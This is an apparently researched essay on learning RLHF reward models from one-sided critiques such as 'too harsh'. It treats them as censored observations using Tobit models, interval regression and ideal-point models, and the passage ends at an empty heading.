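# Treating one-sided critiques as censored observations when learning reward models from human feedback

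## Reward models, critiques and the argument for censoring

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgments of their outputs, which can be text or other behaviour. Most of these judgments are comparisons, in which someone sees two outputs and picks the better one. People also comment in words, and some of their comments are one-sided, such as "too long", "too vague" or "too harsh". These comments indicate the direction in which an output should change, but not by how much.

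Econometricians and survey statisticians have long worked with this kind of data. A respondent who ticks an income bracket reveals only that her income lies between two figures. Statisticians call such an observation censored, because it shows only that a value lies above, below or between known points, and they have methods for estimating the hidden values. If a comment like "too harsh" is also a censored observation, the same methods might turn written comments into a training signal for AI systems.

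### How a reward model learns from comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between its outputs and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs get higher scores. The reward model scores outputs in place of human judges, who could not read every output that the last step produces. It is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that produces the score.

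Developers rely on comparisons largely because comparing is easy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note that tone or politeness rarely has a single correct answer that an annotator could write down, but people can often say which of two answers they prefer. Some interfaces collect more than a choice between two outputs. In early work at the AI company Anthropic, annotators rated each pair on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one output to a strong preference for the other. Lambert reports in *Preference Data* that the researchers still reduced these ratings to a binary signal before training.

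The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, is the usual link between choices and scores. It gives every output a positive strength and sets the probability that one output beats another equal to its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward *r* gives

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

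where *x* is the prompt and the left side is the probability that a judge prefers output A to output B. Equal rewards make the choice a coin toss. A lead of 2 points gives A a probability of 0.88. The rewards are latent values: the model assumes that they exist, but nobody observes them directly, and they show only through the choices people make.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising, over all pairs, the loss

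$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

with $y_c$ for the chosen output and $y_r$ for the rejected one. A pair that the reward model already ranks correctly by 2 points adds 0.13 to the loss. The same pair ranked the wrong way round adds 2.13, so mistaken rankings do most of the work in correcting the model.

Only the difference between two rewards enters these formulas. Scores of 3 and 1 yield exactly the same probability as scores of 103 and 101, and no quantity of comparisons could tell the two sets apart. Statisticians treat this as a question of identification, which asks whether unlimited data of the given kind would fix the quantity sought. Pairwise data identify differences in reward and leave the level open. (The unit is a different matter. Doubling every score would raise that 0.88 to 0.98, so the logistic curve itself fixes how much one point is worth.)

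According to *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), one linear constraint, such as making all scores sum to zero, is enough to set the level of the scores for a fixed list of items, provided that chains of comparisons connect every item with every other. RLHF data tend to lack such chains because annotators typically compare two outputs for the same prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn preference strength, concludes that scores are meaningfully comparable only where similar comparisons connect the outputs.

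A high score therefore means only that an output is better than the alternatives, and it may still be bad. Lambert notes that every output for a prompt can be wrong and one of them will still be chosen. Someone who calls an output "too harsh" is instead comparing it with a limit, which requires no second output. This is a large part of why critiques are attractive as data.

### What a critique adds and what it leaves out

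A pairwise label carries at most one bit of information, as *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) observes in robot training. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that comparisons do not precisely measure how strong a preference is.

Preference labels also don't include the reason for the choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal reward as a weighted sum of attributes, which are qualities an output can have more or less of, such as politeness or length. The label doesn't show which attributes decided the choice or how much each one weighed. The reward model has to infer both from patterns across the whole dataset, and it can easily pick up the wrong ones.

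People's ratings show how this could happen. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 participants first stated what mattered to them in an AI system and then rated 29,347 outputs from 21 language models. The survey did not ask about length, but among outputs for the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a scale of 1 to 100, the strongest association of any feature measured.

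Wang and colleagues studied generative reward models, which write a critique of both outputs before naming the better one. In 20 to 30 per cent of the cases where such a model named the right output, its critique was flawed when compared with human critiques. This can happen because there are only two possible answers, so a model can pick the right one for a bad reason.

A critique is a free-text comment on an output, and it can supply information that the label lacks. For example, "the robot should move faster", from *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, identifies speed as the attribute to change and the direction of the change. Text can also locate an error, identify a broken constraint or suggest a repair. For this reason, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, place it between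 a bare score and a full demonstration in how much it conveys and how much effort it takes to provide.

*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tried to estimate how many pairwise comparisons one written message can replace. Its system searches for good settings of, say, a car design while a decision maker comments on the results, and a language model translates the comments into pairwise preferences. Averaged over ten test problems, one message per round did as well as or better than 8 to 16 comparisons, with the largest advantage in the early rounds. This result probably overstates the value of ordinary critiques. The decision maker was a second language model with a written description of the true objective, and its answers could cover the direction and relative importance of every outcome at once, whereas a critique like "too harsh" covers one attribute and one direction.

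Real critics are also less orderly, so censoring can apply to only part of what they write. In one critique from Wang and colleagues' paper, the critic objects that a message comforting a friend who has lost his job plays down the friend's pain, dismisses his emotions and lacks genuine empathy. Only the last of these three remarks fits readily into the form "too little of something". Another critique faults an answer about the French Revolution for historical inaccuracies, and it would be forced to describe these as an excess of anything.

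Directional remarks, when they occur, seem to carry some information about taste. PRISM's participants also wrote open feedback on each conversation, with a median length of 25 words. Chen and colleagues searched it with a set of text rules and found at least one request for shorter outputs from 7 per cent of participants and for longer outputs from 24 per cent. The true shares are higher, since the rules caught only about a fifth of such requests. Participants who leaned towards "shorter" in their other conversations rewarded length less in their ratings. A shift of one standard deviation towards "shorter" lowered the weight on length by 0.78 points, compared with an average weight of 5.56. Requests about a given conversation showed no detectable link with the weight on length in that conversation. It is therefore unclear whether a remark reflects a reaction to the output at hand or a more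 lasting preference.

A one-sided remark does not give the size of the excess, the point at which it began, or any information about attributes the critic passed over. Human critiques are also expensive, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *EnGRICH* that they accompany only a small fraction of preference data. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls recovering a reward from language a challenging inverse problem, because people speak imprecisely and usage differs between cultures. The censoring proposal addresses a small part of that problem by keeping the attribute and the direction and discarding the rest of the text.

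### The argument in five premises

Suppose an AI assistant comments on student essays, and its comments range in harshness from 0 (no criticism) to 10 (criticism of everything in the essay). A critic has an ideal point of 4, the level of harshness the critic likes best, and objects only to comments outside the tolerance limits of 2 and 6. Suppose also that the reward falls by one point for each point of distance from the ideal.

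| Harshness of the output | Critic's remark | What the remark would show | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "too soft" | below 2 | −3 |
| 3 | none | between 2 and 6 | −1 |
| 5 | none | between 2 and 6 | −1 |
| 7 | "too harsh" | above 6 | −3 |
| 9 | "too harsh" | above 6 | −5 |

Remarks and comparisons are informative for different pairs of outputs. The outputs at 1 and 7 have the same reward, so under the Bradley-Terry model a judge is equally likely to choose either and the label is uninformative, but the two remarks point in opposite directions. The outputs at 7 and 9 receive identical remarks, but a judge would prefer the milder one with probability 0.88.

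The critic does not know any of these quantities as numbers, and an analyst sees only the outputs and the remarks. The argument for treating the remarks as censored observations depends on five premises.

1. The remark concerns one latent value on one scale. "Too harsh" is about harshness, and harshness means the same from one essay to the next. If critics used the phrase for several different qualities, the bounds would belong to different quantities and pooling them would estimate none of them.
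2. The remark shows on which side of a limit the output lies, so that "too harsh" puts it above 6. If critics also said this of outputs at 5, the analyst would place those outputs in the wrong interval.
3. The analyst knows the limit or can estimate it. Otherwise "too harsh" would mean only "above some number", and the remarks would sort outputs into groups without locating them on the scale.
4. Censoring is independent. Given the covariates, which are the recorded facts about the essay, the output and the critic, the placing of the bounds says nothing more about the latent value. If a critic's limit moved with the harshness of the output in some way that the covariates did not capture, the estimates could be wrong by an amount that more data would not reduce.
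5. Silence, the absence of any remark about harshness, means that the output lies within the limits. If critics sometimes let an overly harsh output pass without comment, the analyst would count it as acceptable.

These premises are meant to show that the reward can be recovered with an interval likelihood, which is the probability under a model that the latent value falls between the observed bounds. The analyst chooses the model that makes the observed intervals most probable, uses it to estimate each output's harshness, and converts that estimate into a reward. The conversion requires the critic's ideal point, which can't be inferred from the remarks because a critic with the same limits and an ideal point of 3 would have written the same ones.

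Medlar, Liu and colleagues (2021) have already treated critiques as censored observations. In *Critiquing-based Modeling of Subjective Preferences*, they converted answers of "too much" or "too little" into censored intervals and fitted them with interval regression. In the simplest test, they handed 60 people a jar of jelly beans and asked each person whether it held more or fewer beans than a random number between 0 and 1,000, drawn separately for each person. The answers implied an estimate of 455 beans (95 per cent confidence interval 383 to 527), and the same people's direct guesses averaged 466. The jar held 568, so the method recovered what people believed, including their error. That is the right target when the quantity is a preference. In a second study, 50 people played 150 games of Tetris at different speeds and said after each game whether it should have been faster or slower.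 The researchers used these answers to estimate the speed that suited the average player.

In both cases the latent value was the person's own (a belief about the jar, a favourite speed), and the bound was the number or speed that the researchers had set. The essay example reverses these roles, because the critic's limit is the bound and the output's harshness is the latent value. The studies were also designed so that most of the premises held. The question named one attribute and allowed two answers, so participants could not raise a different attribute or stay silent. The researchers knew every bound, and in the jelly bean test they had set it at random. A critic who writes freely, by contrast, chooses which attribute to mention, never states the limit and may not mention harshness at all.

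## Censored observations and the interval likelihood

In 1958 the economist James Tobin published a method for modeling household spending on durable goods, which cannot be negative and is zero for many households in any given year. Amemiya's survey *Tobit Models* credits him with the first economic regression model that accounted for such a limit. The name "Tobit" came later, as Enami and Mullahy (2008) recount in *Tobit at Fifty*.

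The zeros hide differences between households. One household may have nearly bought a refrigerator, while another would not have bought one at half the price, but both appear in the data as zero. A straight line fitted to these figures treats the two households alike and is too flat.

### The Tobit likelihood

Tobin's solution was to assume a latent value $y^*$ behind each household's spending, which depends on covariates $x$ (such as income) and on a random error with a normal distribution:

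$$y^* = x'\beta + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad y = \max(0, y^*)$$

The analyst sees *y* and wants to know $\beta$, the effect of the covariates on the latent value. The maximum likelihood estimates are the $\beta$ and $\sigma$ that make the recorded data most probable, so the likelihood must include a term for the probability of each household's record.

For a household that spent 300 dollars, the latent value is known exactly, and its term is the height of the normal curve at 300. For a household that spent nothing, the analyst knows only that $y^*$ was zero or less, and its term is the whole area under the curve below zero. With $\phi$ for the standard normal density and $\Phi$ for the area to the left of a point, the logarithm of the likelihood is

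$$\log L = \sum_{y_i > 0} \log\left[\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\phi\left(\frac{y_i - x_i'\beta}{\sigma}\right)\right] + \sum_{y_i = 0} \log \Phi\left(\frac{-x_i'\beta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 200 dollars. If the model predicts a latent value of 200 for a household that bought nothing, that household's likelihood term is $\Phi(-1)$, or 0.16. A prediction of −200 would raise the term to 0.84. The term keeps rising as the prediction falls, so a zero is evidence for a low latent value but not for any particular one.

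The sum mixes densities with probabilities, which is unusual. Greene (2010), in the textbook chapter *Limited Dependent Variables*, credits Amemiya with proving that maximising it still works as usual. If the model is right, the estimates approach the true values as the sample grows.

Whether Tobin's households had a hidden value is debatable, since nobody can spend a negative amount. Greene (2005), in *Censored Data and Truncated Distributions*, distinguishes this case, where zero is a choice, from a sold-out sports event, where demand exceeded the number of tickets sold. The same likelihood applies to both. The censoring proposal treats "too harsh" like the sold-out event, assuming that a true value exists but was not observed.

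### Interval regression

Income brackets go one step further than Tobin's data, because they contain no exact figures at all. Each observation then contributes the probability that the latent value falls between a lower bound *l* and an upper bound *u*. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the latent value, this probability is $F(u) - F(l)$, and with normal errors it becomes

$$P(l < y^* < u) = \Phi\left(\frac{u - x'\beta}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{l - x'\beta}{\sigma}\right)$$

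An observation with no upper bound has $u = \infty$, which makes the first term 1. One with no lower bound has $l = -\infty$, which makes the second term 0. The difference between the two terms is the interval likelihood, and the Tobit model's probability for zeros is a special case of it.

Stata's manual entry for its interval regression command, *intreg*, uses fictional data on the wages of 488 women. No wage is recorded exactly; 468 lie between two figures, 14 are in the lowest bracket, and 6 are in the open top bracket. The model's coefficients are still in dollars, and each additional year of schooling is associated with $1,335 more in yearly wages. The formula takes the bounds as given, so it also requires independent censoring, an assumption that Cui (2022) states at the start of *From Risk Sets to Martingales* for data with only a lower bound.

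The essay assistant fits this framework if the critic's limits of 2 and 6 are known. Suppose that the harshness of its outputs follows a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. (About 1 per cent of that curve lies outside the scale of 0 to 10, which the example ignores.) The limit of 6 is half a standard deviation above the mean and the limit of 2 is one and a half below it, so

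- "too harsh" has probability $1 - \Phi(0.5) = 0.31$,
- silence has probability $\Phi(0.5) - \Phi(-1.5) = 0.62$,
- "too soft" has probability $\Phi(-1.5) = 0.07$.

### What a single remark implies

Once the distribution is known, a remark also yields a best guess of the output's harshness, namely the average of the part of the curve that lies between the bounds. Statisticians call this the truncated-normal mean. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the whole curve, and let $a = (l-\mu)/\sigma$ and $b = (u-\mu)/\sigma$ be the bounds in standard deviations from it. The slope of $\phi(z)$ is $-z\phi(z)$, so the integral of $z\phi(z)$ from *a* to *b* is simply $\phi(a) - \phi(b)$. Dividing by the probability of the interval and converting back to the original units gives

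$$E[y^* \mid l < y^* < u] = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{\phi(a) - \phi(b)}{\Phi(b) - \Phi(a)}$$

With only a lower bound, the fraction reduces to $\phi(a)/(1-\Phi(a))$, the inverse Mills ratio. For "too harsh" it is 0.352/0.309 = 1.14, so the implied harshness is 5 + 2 × 1.14 = 7.28. For silence the fraction is (0.130 − 0.352)/0.625 = −0.36, which gives an implied harshness of 4.29. For "too soft" it is −0.130/0.067 = −1.94, which gives 1.12.

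| Critic's response | Bounds | Probability | Implied mean | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "too soft" | below 2 | 0.07 | 1.12 | 0.77 |
| silence | 2 to 6 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 1.06 |
| "too harsh" | above 6 | 0.31 | 7.28 | 1.04 |

The last column shows the remaining uncertainty. The standard deviation of the analyst's guess about harshness is 2 before reading the critique and about 1 afterwards. Averaged over the three possible responses, the critique removes 73 per cent of the variance. That is a large reduction for a two-word remark, but it is the best case, in which every premise holds and the limits are known without error.

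The figure of 7.28 depends as much on the assumed curve as on the remark. "Too harsh" would imply 6.88 if the assistant's outputs averaged 3 instead of 5, and 8.58 if they averaged 8.

### Why midpoints and limits give biased answers

A simpler method is to replace each interval with a number and run an ordinary regression. Analysts often do this with income brackets. *Imputing a continuous income* describes the common procedure, which assigns everyone in a bracket its midpoint and uses an arbitrary figure for the open brackets at either end.

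This procedure can estimate an average accurately but still distort the difference between assistants. On the scale of 0 to 10, the midpoints for the three responses are 1, 4 and 8, and they average 5.03 over the assistant's outputs, close to the true mean of 5. For a second assistant with a true mean of 7 and the same limits and spread, the midpoints average 6.75, so a true difference of 2 points shrinks to 1.71. If the analyst enters 10 for "too harsh" instead of 8, the difference becomes 2.48. The size of the estimated effect therefore depends on an arbitrary choice by the analyst.

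Entering the limits as values is worse. With 2 for "too soft", 4 for silence and 6 for "too harsh", the difference between the assistants falls to 0.89, less than half its true size. Tobin's zeros have the same defect, because each zero is a limit entered as a value. Greene gives an example from a study of working hours, in which 46 per cent of the 2,798 Black wives in the sample had a job. The estimated effect of having small children was 353 fewer hours a year with least squares and 824 fewer with the Tobit model. A rule of thumb is to divide the least squares estimate by the share of exact observations, which here gives 767. This correction can't be used for critiques, because none of them are exact observations.

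Stewart (1983), in *On Least Squares Estimation when the Dependent Variable is Grouped*, derived the bias for bracketed data in general, assuming that the covariates are normal. The problem also arises in surveys that ask people to mark on a card what they would pay for a good with no market price. Using such data, *OLS versus ML estimation of non-market resource values* concludes that, depending on the card's design, midpoints can distort both the estimates and the inferences about which variables matter. Yang (2018) notes that, in survival data, midpoints can also make the results look more precise than they are, because the analysis treats a guess as a measurement.

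### Truncated, missing and ordered data

A censored observation is easy to confuse with other kinds of incomplete data, and each kind calls for a different likelihood.

In truncated data, whole cases are missing and the analyst does not know how many. Greene illustrates the difference from censoring with an arena of 20,000 seats that sells out a quarter of its events. If the average attendance of 18,000 covers all events, ticket demand has an estimated mean of 18,362 and a standard deviation of 2,426. If it covers only the events that did not sell out, the estimates are 18,772 and 1,820. A company that stores an output only when a user complains about it has a truncated sample, and an analyst who applied the interval likelihood to the complaints alone would conclude that the assistant is harsher or softer than it is.

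If a value is missing, its bounds are minus and plus infinity. That interval has probability 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the observation has no effect on the estimates. Whether to code silence this way or as "between 2 and 6" depends on what silence means. Coding it as missing would discard 62 per cent of the responses in the example.

When categories are ordered but the limits between them are unknown, ordered probit estimates those limits, called cut points, together with $\beta$. Ordered logit does the same but uses a logistic distribution instead of a normal one. Such data have no units, so the analyst has to fix the scale by convention, usually by setting $\sigma$ to 1. Greene notes that this convention is unnecessary when the limits are known, because they set the scale of the latent value.

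### Critiques contain no exact values

Tobin knew exactly how much most of the buying households had spent, and those figures fixed the scale of his latent variable. Critics never give an exact score such as 7.3, so every critique is censored. This makes the model closer to the probit, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, than to Tobin's.

*On a General Computer Algorithm for the Analysis of Models* (Nelson, 1976) sets out what such data can identify. Suppose a critic either says "too harsh" or says nothing, with a single fixed limit of 6. If the critic complains 31 per cent of the time, the limit lies half a standard deviation above the mean. A mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 4 with a standard deviation of 4 both fit this result, and no amount of such data could distinguish them.

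A second known limit determines both the mean and the standard deviation. A 7 per cent share of "too soft" puts the limit of 2 at one and a half standard deviations below the mean. The two limits are then 2 standard deviations apart and also 4 points apart, so one standard deviation is 2 points and the mean is 5. Known limits that vary from case to case also determine the scale. In Nelson's example, a job seeker accepts a wage offer only if it meets her expectation. Because the offers differ and the analyst sees them, the analyst can estimate the scale of the expectations in dollars. The jelly bean test, with its randomly drawn numbers, also had limits that varied.

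If every critique has the same two limits, interval regression is an ordered probit in other units, because dividing everything by $\sigma$ turns one model into the other, with the same fit and the same ranking of outputs. The limits 2 and 6 then only set the origin and unit of the reward scale. Known limits add information about the outputs only when they differ between critics or tasks. In practice the limits are rarely known, and whether they can be estimated is a separate question.

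### Training a neural network on intervals

A neural network can take the place of the linear predictor $x'\beta$. Let $f(x)$ be the harshness that the network predicts for an output, and let the bounds in standard deviations now be $a = (l - f(x))/\sigma$ and $b = (u - f(x))/\sigma$. The loss for one observation is the negative logarithm of its interval probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big[\Phi(b) - \Phi(a)\big]$$

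Training needs the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with the prediction. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f} = \frac{\phi(b) - \phi(a)}{\sigma\,[\Phi(b) - \Phi(a)]} = \frac{f(x) - E[y^* \mid l < y^* < u]}{\sigma^2}$$

The right-hand side again contains the truncated-normal mean, now centred on the network's prediction. It is the gradient of an ordinary squared error (halved, and divided by $\sigma^2$) with the implied mean in place of the missing value. Each training step in effect fills in the network's best estimate of the harshness and moves the prediction towards it. The same procedure works for linear models, where an algorithm that Greene describes for the Tobit model alternates between computing the expected values of the censored observations and running least squares on the completed data. Unlike midpoints, the filled-in values change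 as the model improves.

When the network predicts 5, the gradient is −0.57 for "too harsh", +0.18 for silence and +0.97 for "too soft". Training moves against the gradient, so "too harsh" raises the prediction and the other two responses lower it. The gradient for "too harsh" is only −0.07 when the network predicts 9, which is well inside the permitted range, and −1.41 when it predicts 1.

With normal errors, this pull keeps growing as the prediction moves further from the bound. This is a problem when the remarks come from free text, because a single sarcastic or misread "too harsh" can shift the network more than several correct remarks. A logistic curve limits the pull. The loss for "too harsh" becomes $-\log \sigma_L\big((f(x) - 6)/s\big)$, where $\sigma_L$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model and *s* sets the spread, and its gradient with respect to $f(x)$ never exceeds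 $1/s$ in size. If *s* is 1, this is the pairwise loss with 6 in place of the second output's score, so a developer could train on one-sided remarks with code written for comparisons.

The spread $\sigma$ can be a fixed number, a single trained parameter or a second output of the network. Stata offers a linear version of the last option, in which $\log \sigma$ depends on chosen covariates. Unlike the likelihood of a neural network, that of a linear Tobit model has a single peak after a change of variables, so the usual search methods find it quickly.

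### Wrong distributions and unequal variances

Least squares estimates still converge to the right coefficients when the errors are not normal or have unequal variances. Censored models lack this guarantee, because the assumed error distribution determines what the analyst infers about the unobserved values. According to Greene, ignoring unequal variances in a Tobit model makes the estimates converge to the wrong values, and there is no general rule for the size or direction of the bias. Robust standard errors don't fix this, because they only describe the precision of the estimates.

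Nelson (1981), in *A Test for Misspecification in the Censored Normal Model*, measured the error from wrongly assuming a single standard deviation in a simple case without covariates. Half of the latent values came from a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation of the other half, both halves had a mean of −0.5, and the data showed exact values only above zero. Even with unlimited data, the model underestimated the mean by 0.164. Its estimate of the share of values above zero, which the analyst could observe directly, was off by only 0.004.

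The same thing can happen with critiques. Suppose that the essay assistant's harshness still averages 5, but has a standard deviation of 1 on short essays and 3 on long ones, and that half the essays are short. The critic will then say "too harsh" for 26 per cent of outputs and "too soft" for 8 per cent. An analyst who assumes one normal curve for all essays will estimate a mean of 4.76 and a standard deviation of 1.96. The estimated average harshness of "too harsh" outputs will be 7.19, but the true average is 7.60. The fitted model still reproduces all three shares exactly, so the analyst could not detect the mistake from the totals.

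Nelson's 1981 paper proposes a test for such errors in Tobin's kind of data, following a general recipe by the econometrician Jerry Hausman. It compares two estimates of the same quantity, the share of observations above the limit. One is the share *P* that the analyst counts in the sample, which is reliable whatever the distribution. The other is the share $\hat\Phi$ that the fitted normal model implies, which is more precise if the model is right and generally wrong if it is not. With *N* observations and $\hat V$ for the estimated large-sample variance of each estimate, scaled by *N*, the test statistic is

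$$m = \frac{N\,(P - \hat\Phi)^2}{\hat V(P) - \hat V(\hat\Phi)}$$

If the model is right, *m* exceeds 3.84 in about 5 per cent of large samples. Nelson tried the test on simulated data in which the standard deviations were either equal or differed by a factor of two.

| Sample size | Mean of the latent values | Standard deviations | Samples in which the test rejected the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.5 | equal | 7 of 100 |
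| 100 | −0.5 | unequal | 6 of 50 |
| 250 | −0.5 | unequal | 12 of 50 |
| 500 | −0.5 | unequal | 23 of 50 |
| 100 | +0.5 | unequal | 3 of 50 |
| 1,000 | +0.5 | unequal | 48 of 50 |

The test missed most of the errors with samples of a few hundred and detected nearly all of them with samples of 1,000. A rejection also does not show which assumption failed.

The test is harder to apply to critiques because it depends on exact values. Without them, the essay analyst has two free shares and two parameters to fit, so the implied shares always equal the counted ones and *m* is uninformative. Covariates help a little, because the analyst can check whether the predicted share of "too harsh" matches the real share for short and long essays separately. This would expose the problem in the example above.

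More categories also help. Stata's manual compares interval regression on wage data with an ordered probit, whose eight free cut points can fit a skewed distribution. The log likelihood was −856 for interval regression and −763 for the ordered probit, suggesting that wages were not normally distributed. Using log wages raised the log likelihood of interval regression to −773. With only three responses and fixed limits, the two models would always have the same log likelihood.

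### Turnbull's estimator

An analyst who doubts that a normal distribution fits can estimate the distribution without assuming its shape. Turnbull (1976), in *The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data*, showed how to do this from intervals alone. The method is still in use, and Belzile (2026), in *Nonparametric maximum likelihood estimation for survival data*, documents a current software version.

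The method first finds the stretches of the scale where placing probability raises the likelihood most. Suppose four remarks, from critics with different known limits, place the harshness of four outputs in the intervals 0 to 5, 3 to 7, 6 to 9 and 6 to 10. All the probability then belongs in two stretches, 3 to 5 and 6 to 7, because each lies inside more of the intervals than the parts of the scale next to it.

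The algorithm then divides the probability between the stretches, starting with one half each and updating the split repeatedly. The first output must belong to the lower stretch and the last two to the upper one. The second could belong to either, so the algorithm counts half of it toward each. The upper stretch now has 2.5 of the 4 outputs, so its probability becomes 0.625. Splitting the second output in this new proportion raises that probability to 0.656, and further rounds approach two thirds. Turnbull proved that the likelihood rises during these updates and that their limit maximises it.

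The estimate does not show where the probability lies within a stretch, because moving it within the stretch leaves the likelihood unchanged. This matters a great deal when a critic's limits are fixed. The three intervals in the essay example do not overlap, so Turnbull's estimator returns 0.07, 0.62 and 0.31, the same shares the analyst would get by counting. The "too harsh" outputs might all sit just above 6 or all sit at 10, and the assistant's average harshness could be anything from 3.1 to 7.0. The mean of exactly 5 obtained from the same three shares depended on assuming a normal curve.

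## What the remark "too harsh" bounds

The interval likelihood requires known bounds. Whether an analyst can justifiably place every "too harsh" output above 6 and give it a low reward depends on what critics mean by the phrase and how harshness affects the reward. Linguists have studied the meaning of "too", and food researchers have long asked people both whether a drink is too sweet and how much they like it.

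### The meaning of "too"

Gradable adjectives such as "harsh", "long" and "heavy" order things on a scale, and each applies only to things that reach some threshold on it. In *Pragmatic Reasoning and Semantic Convention*, Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues distinguish phrases that fix this threshold from bare adjectives, which leave it open. If a pole is "too long to fit in the rack", the threshold is the greatest length that fits. If the pole is just "long", the threshold depends on the context and stays uncertain. A shopper looking at garden poles of 1 to 3 metres would be unsure whether to call some of them long, even with every length marked.

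*The Meaning of Too, Enough, and So... That* (2003), by the linguist Cécile Meier, treats "too" as a comparison between two amounts. Take an output *x* with harshness *h(x)* and a purpose *Q*, such as helping the student to revise. In simplified form, Meier's definition makes "too harsh" true when

$$h(x) > \max\{d : \text{an output of harshness } d \text{ could still serve } Q\}$$

The right side is the tolerance limit. Both sides are amounts of harshness, and reward does not appear in either. A critic who says "too harsh" without naming a purpose still has one in mind, and the analyst has to guess it.

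Erlewine (2024), in *When just enough is too much*, argues that "too" means that the amount itself prevents the purpose, rather than that the amount exceeds a maximum. The two accounts usually agree. For example, if people may drive only from age 18 to 70, anyone over 70 is too old to drive on either account. Erlewine also proves that excessive amounts normally form an interval with a lower bound and no upper bound, which is the interval the censoring model assigns to "too harsh".

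The accounts differ in unusual cases. One dog park bars dogs weighing 26 pounds or more from its small run, so a dog of exactly 26 pounds is too heavy, even though there is no greatest permitted weight. The difference does not matter for a continuous latent value, because any single point has probability zero.

Two examples that Erlewine takes from the linguist Roger Schwarzschild have more serious consequences. The sun is too hot to touch, but even if it were cooler, it would be too far away to touch. Similarly, an output that is too harsh may have other faults, so making it milder may not make it acceptable. In the second example, a fair gives a discount to visitors under 12 or over 65, and Janet, whose age is in between, is both too old and too young to get it. A critic might likewise welcome either brief encouragement or a full, severe review, but dislike anything in between. "Too harsh"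 would still put a correct lower bound on the output's harshness, but a much harsher output might please the critic.

This work supports the premise that "too harsh" means, at least literally, that an output is above a limit. The evidence is judgments about carefully built sentences, so it does not show how accurately critics use the phrase when they comment on real outputs.

### From harshness to reward

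To infer reward from harshness, the analyst needs a model of how much the critic likes each level of harshness. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed one that fits the essay example. *Ranking patterns of the unfolding model and arrangements* describes its one-dimensional form, in which people judge objects by a single shared attribute and prefer whichever lies closer to their ideal point. *As you like it* (2018) notes that too much of an attribute can then be just as undesirable as too little. *PAL* (2024) uses the model in reward learning for language models.

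With an ideal point of 4 and a penalty that grows with the square of the distance, the reward for harshness is

$$r(h) = -(h-4)^2$$

Both "too harsh" (*h* above 6) and "too soft" (*h* below 2) mean that the reward is below −4, so an analyst who records only the reward bound loses the direction of the remark.

This loss is serious. The essay assistant's harshness averages 5, and its critic objects to 38 per cent of its outputs, mostly for being too harsh. If another assistant averaged 3 with the same spread, the critic would also object to 38 per cent of its outputs, but mostly for being too soft. The reward bounds for the two assistants would look the same, even though the first should become milder and the second harsher.

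Training can even move a prediction away from the truth. Suppose a network predicts a harshness of 3.5 for an output whose true harshness is 7. Training on the remark "too harsh" raises the prediction. If the analyst has recorded only "reward below −4", training instead raises the probability that the harshness is either below 2 or above 6. Because 3.5 is closer to 2 than to 6, this lowers the prediction.

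The two remarks imply the same reward bound only because both limits are 2 points from the ideal. If the lower limit were 3, "too soft" would mean only that the reward is below −1. Bounding harshness therefore requires only the limit, but bounding the reward also requires the ideal point and the shape of the reward curve.

### When other attributes compensate

An output's total reward also depends on its other attributes. Let *g* stand for everything they contribute:

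$$R = -(h-4)^2 + g$$

Suppose that accuracy is the only other attribute and adds at most 12 points. A fully accurate set of comments with a harshness of 7 has a total reward of −9 + 12 = 3. A set with the ideal harshness of 4 has a total of only 2 if its mistakes reduce the accuracy term to 2 points. The critic would prefer the first set, even though they would call it too harsh.

"Too harsh" means the first term is below −4, so the total reward is below *g* − 4. If *g* has no known maximum, this gives no upper bound on the total. If *g* is at most 12, the total must be below 8, which rules out only the very best outputs.

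The remark "too harsh" is still evidence about the total reward. With the normal curve from the essay example, the harshness term averages −11.8 for outputs the critic calls "too harsh" and −1.2 for outputs the critic says nothing about. If accuracy is unrelated to harshness, the total reward differs by the same 10.6 points on average. If each point of harshness comes with 2 points' worth of accuracy, the difference shrinks to 4.7 points. An analyst who trains the total reward directly on "too harsh" would confuse these two cases.

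A safer design uses the remark to train an estimate of harshness and learns separately how harshness affects the total reward. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a suitable structure, the compositional preference model of Go and colleagues, which scores an output as a weighted sum of several features. Bounds from critiques could train the harshness feature, and comparisons could train the weights. But a weighted sum rises or falls steadily with each feature, so harshness would have to enter the sum as a distance from its ideal level.

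Ideal-point reward models already include the distance between an output and the ideal, but they have no explicit harshness scale. They place outputs in a learned space, and none of its axes has to correspond to harshness. A bound on harshness cannot be applied until someone finds the direction in that space that represents it.

### Evidence from food research

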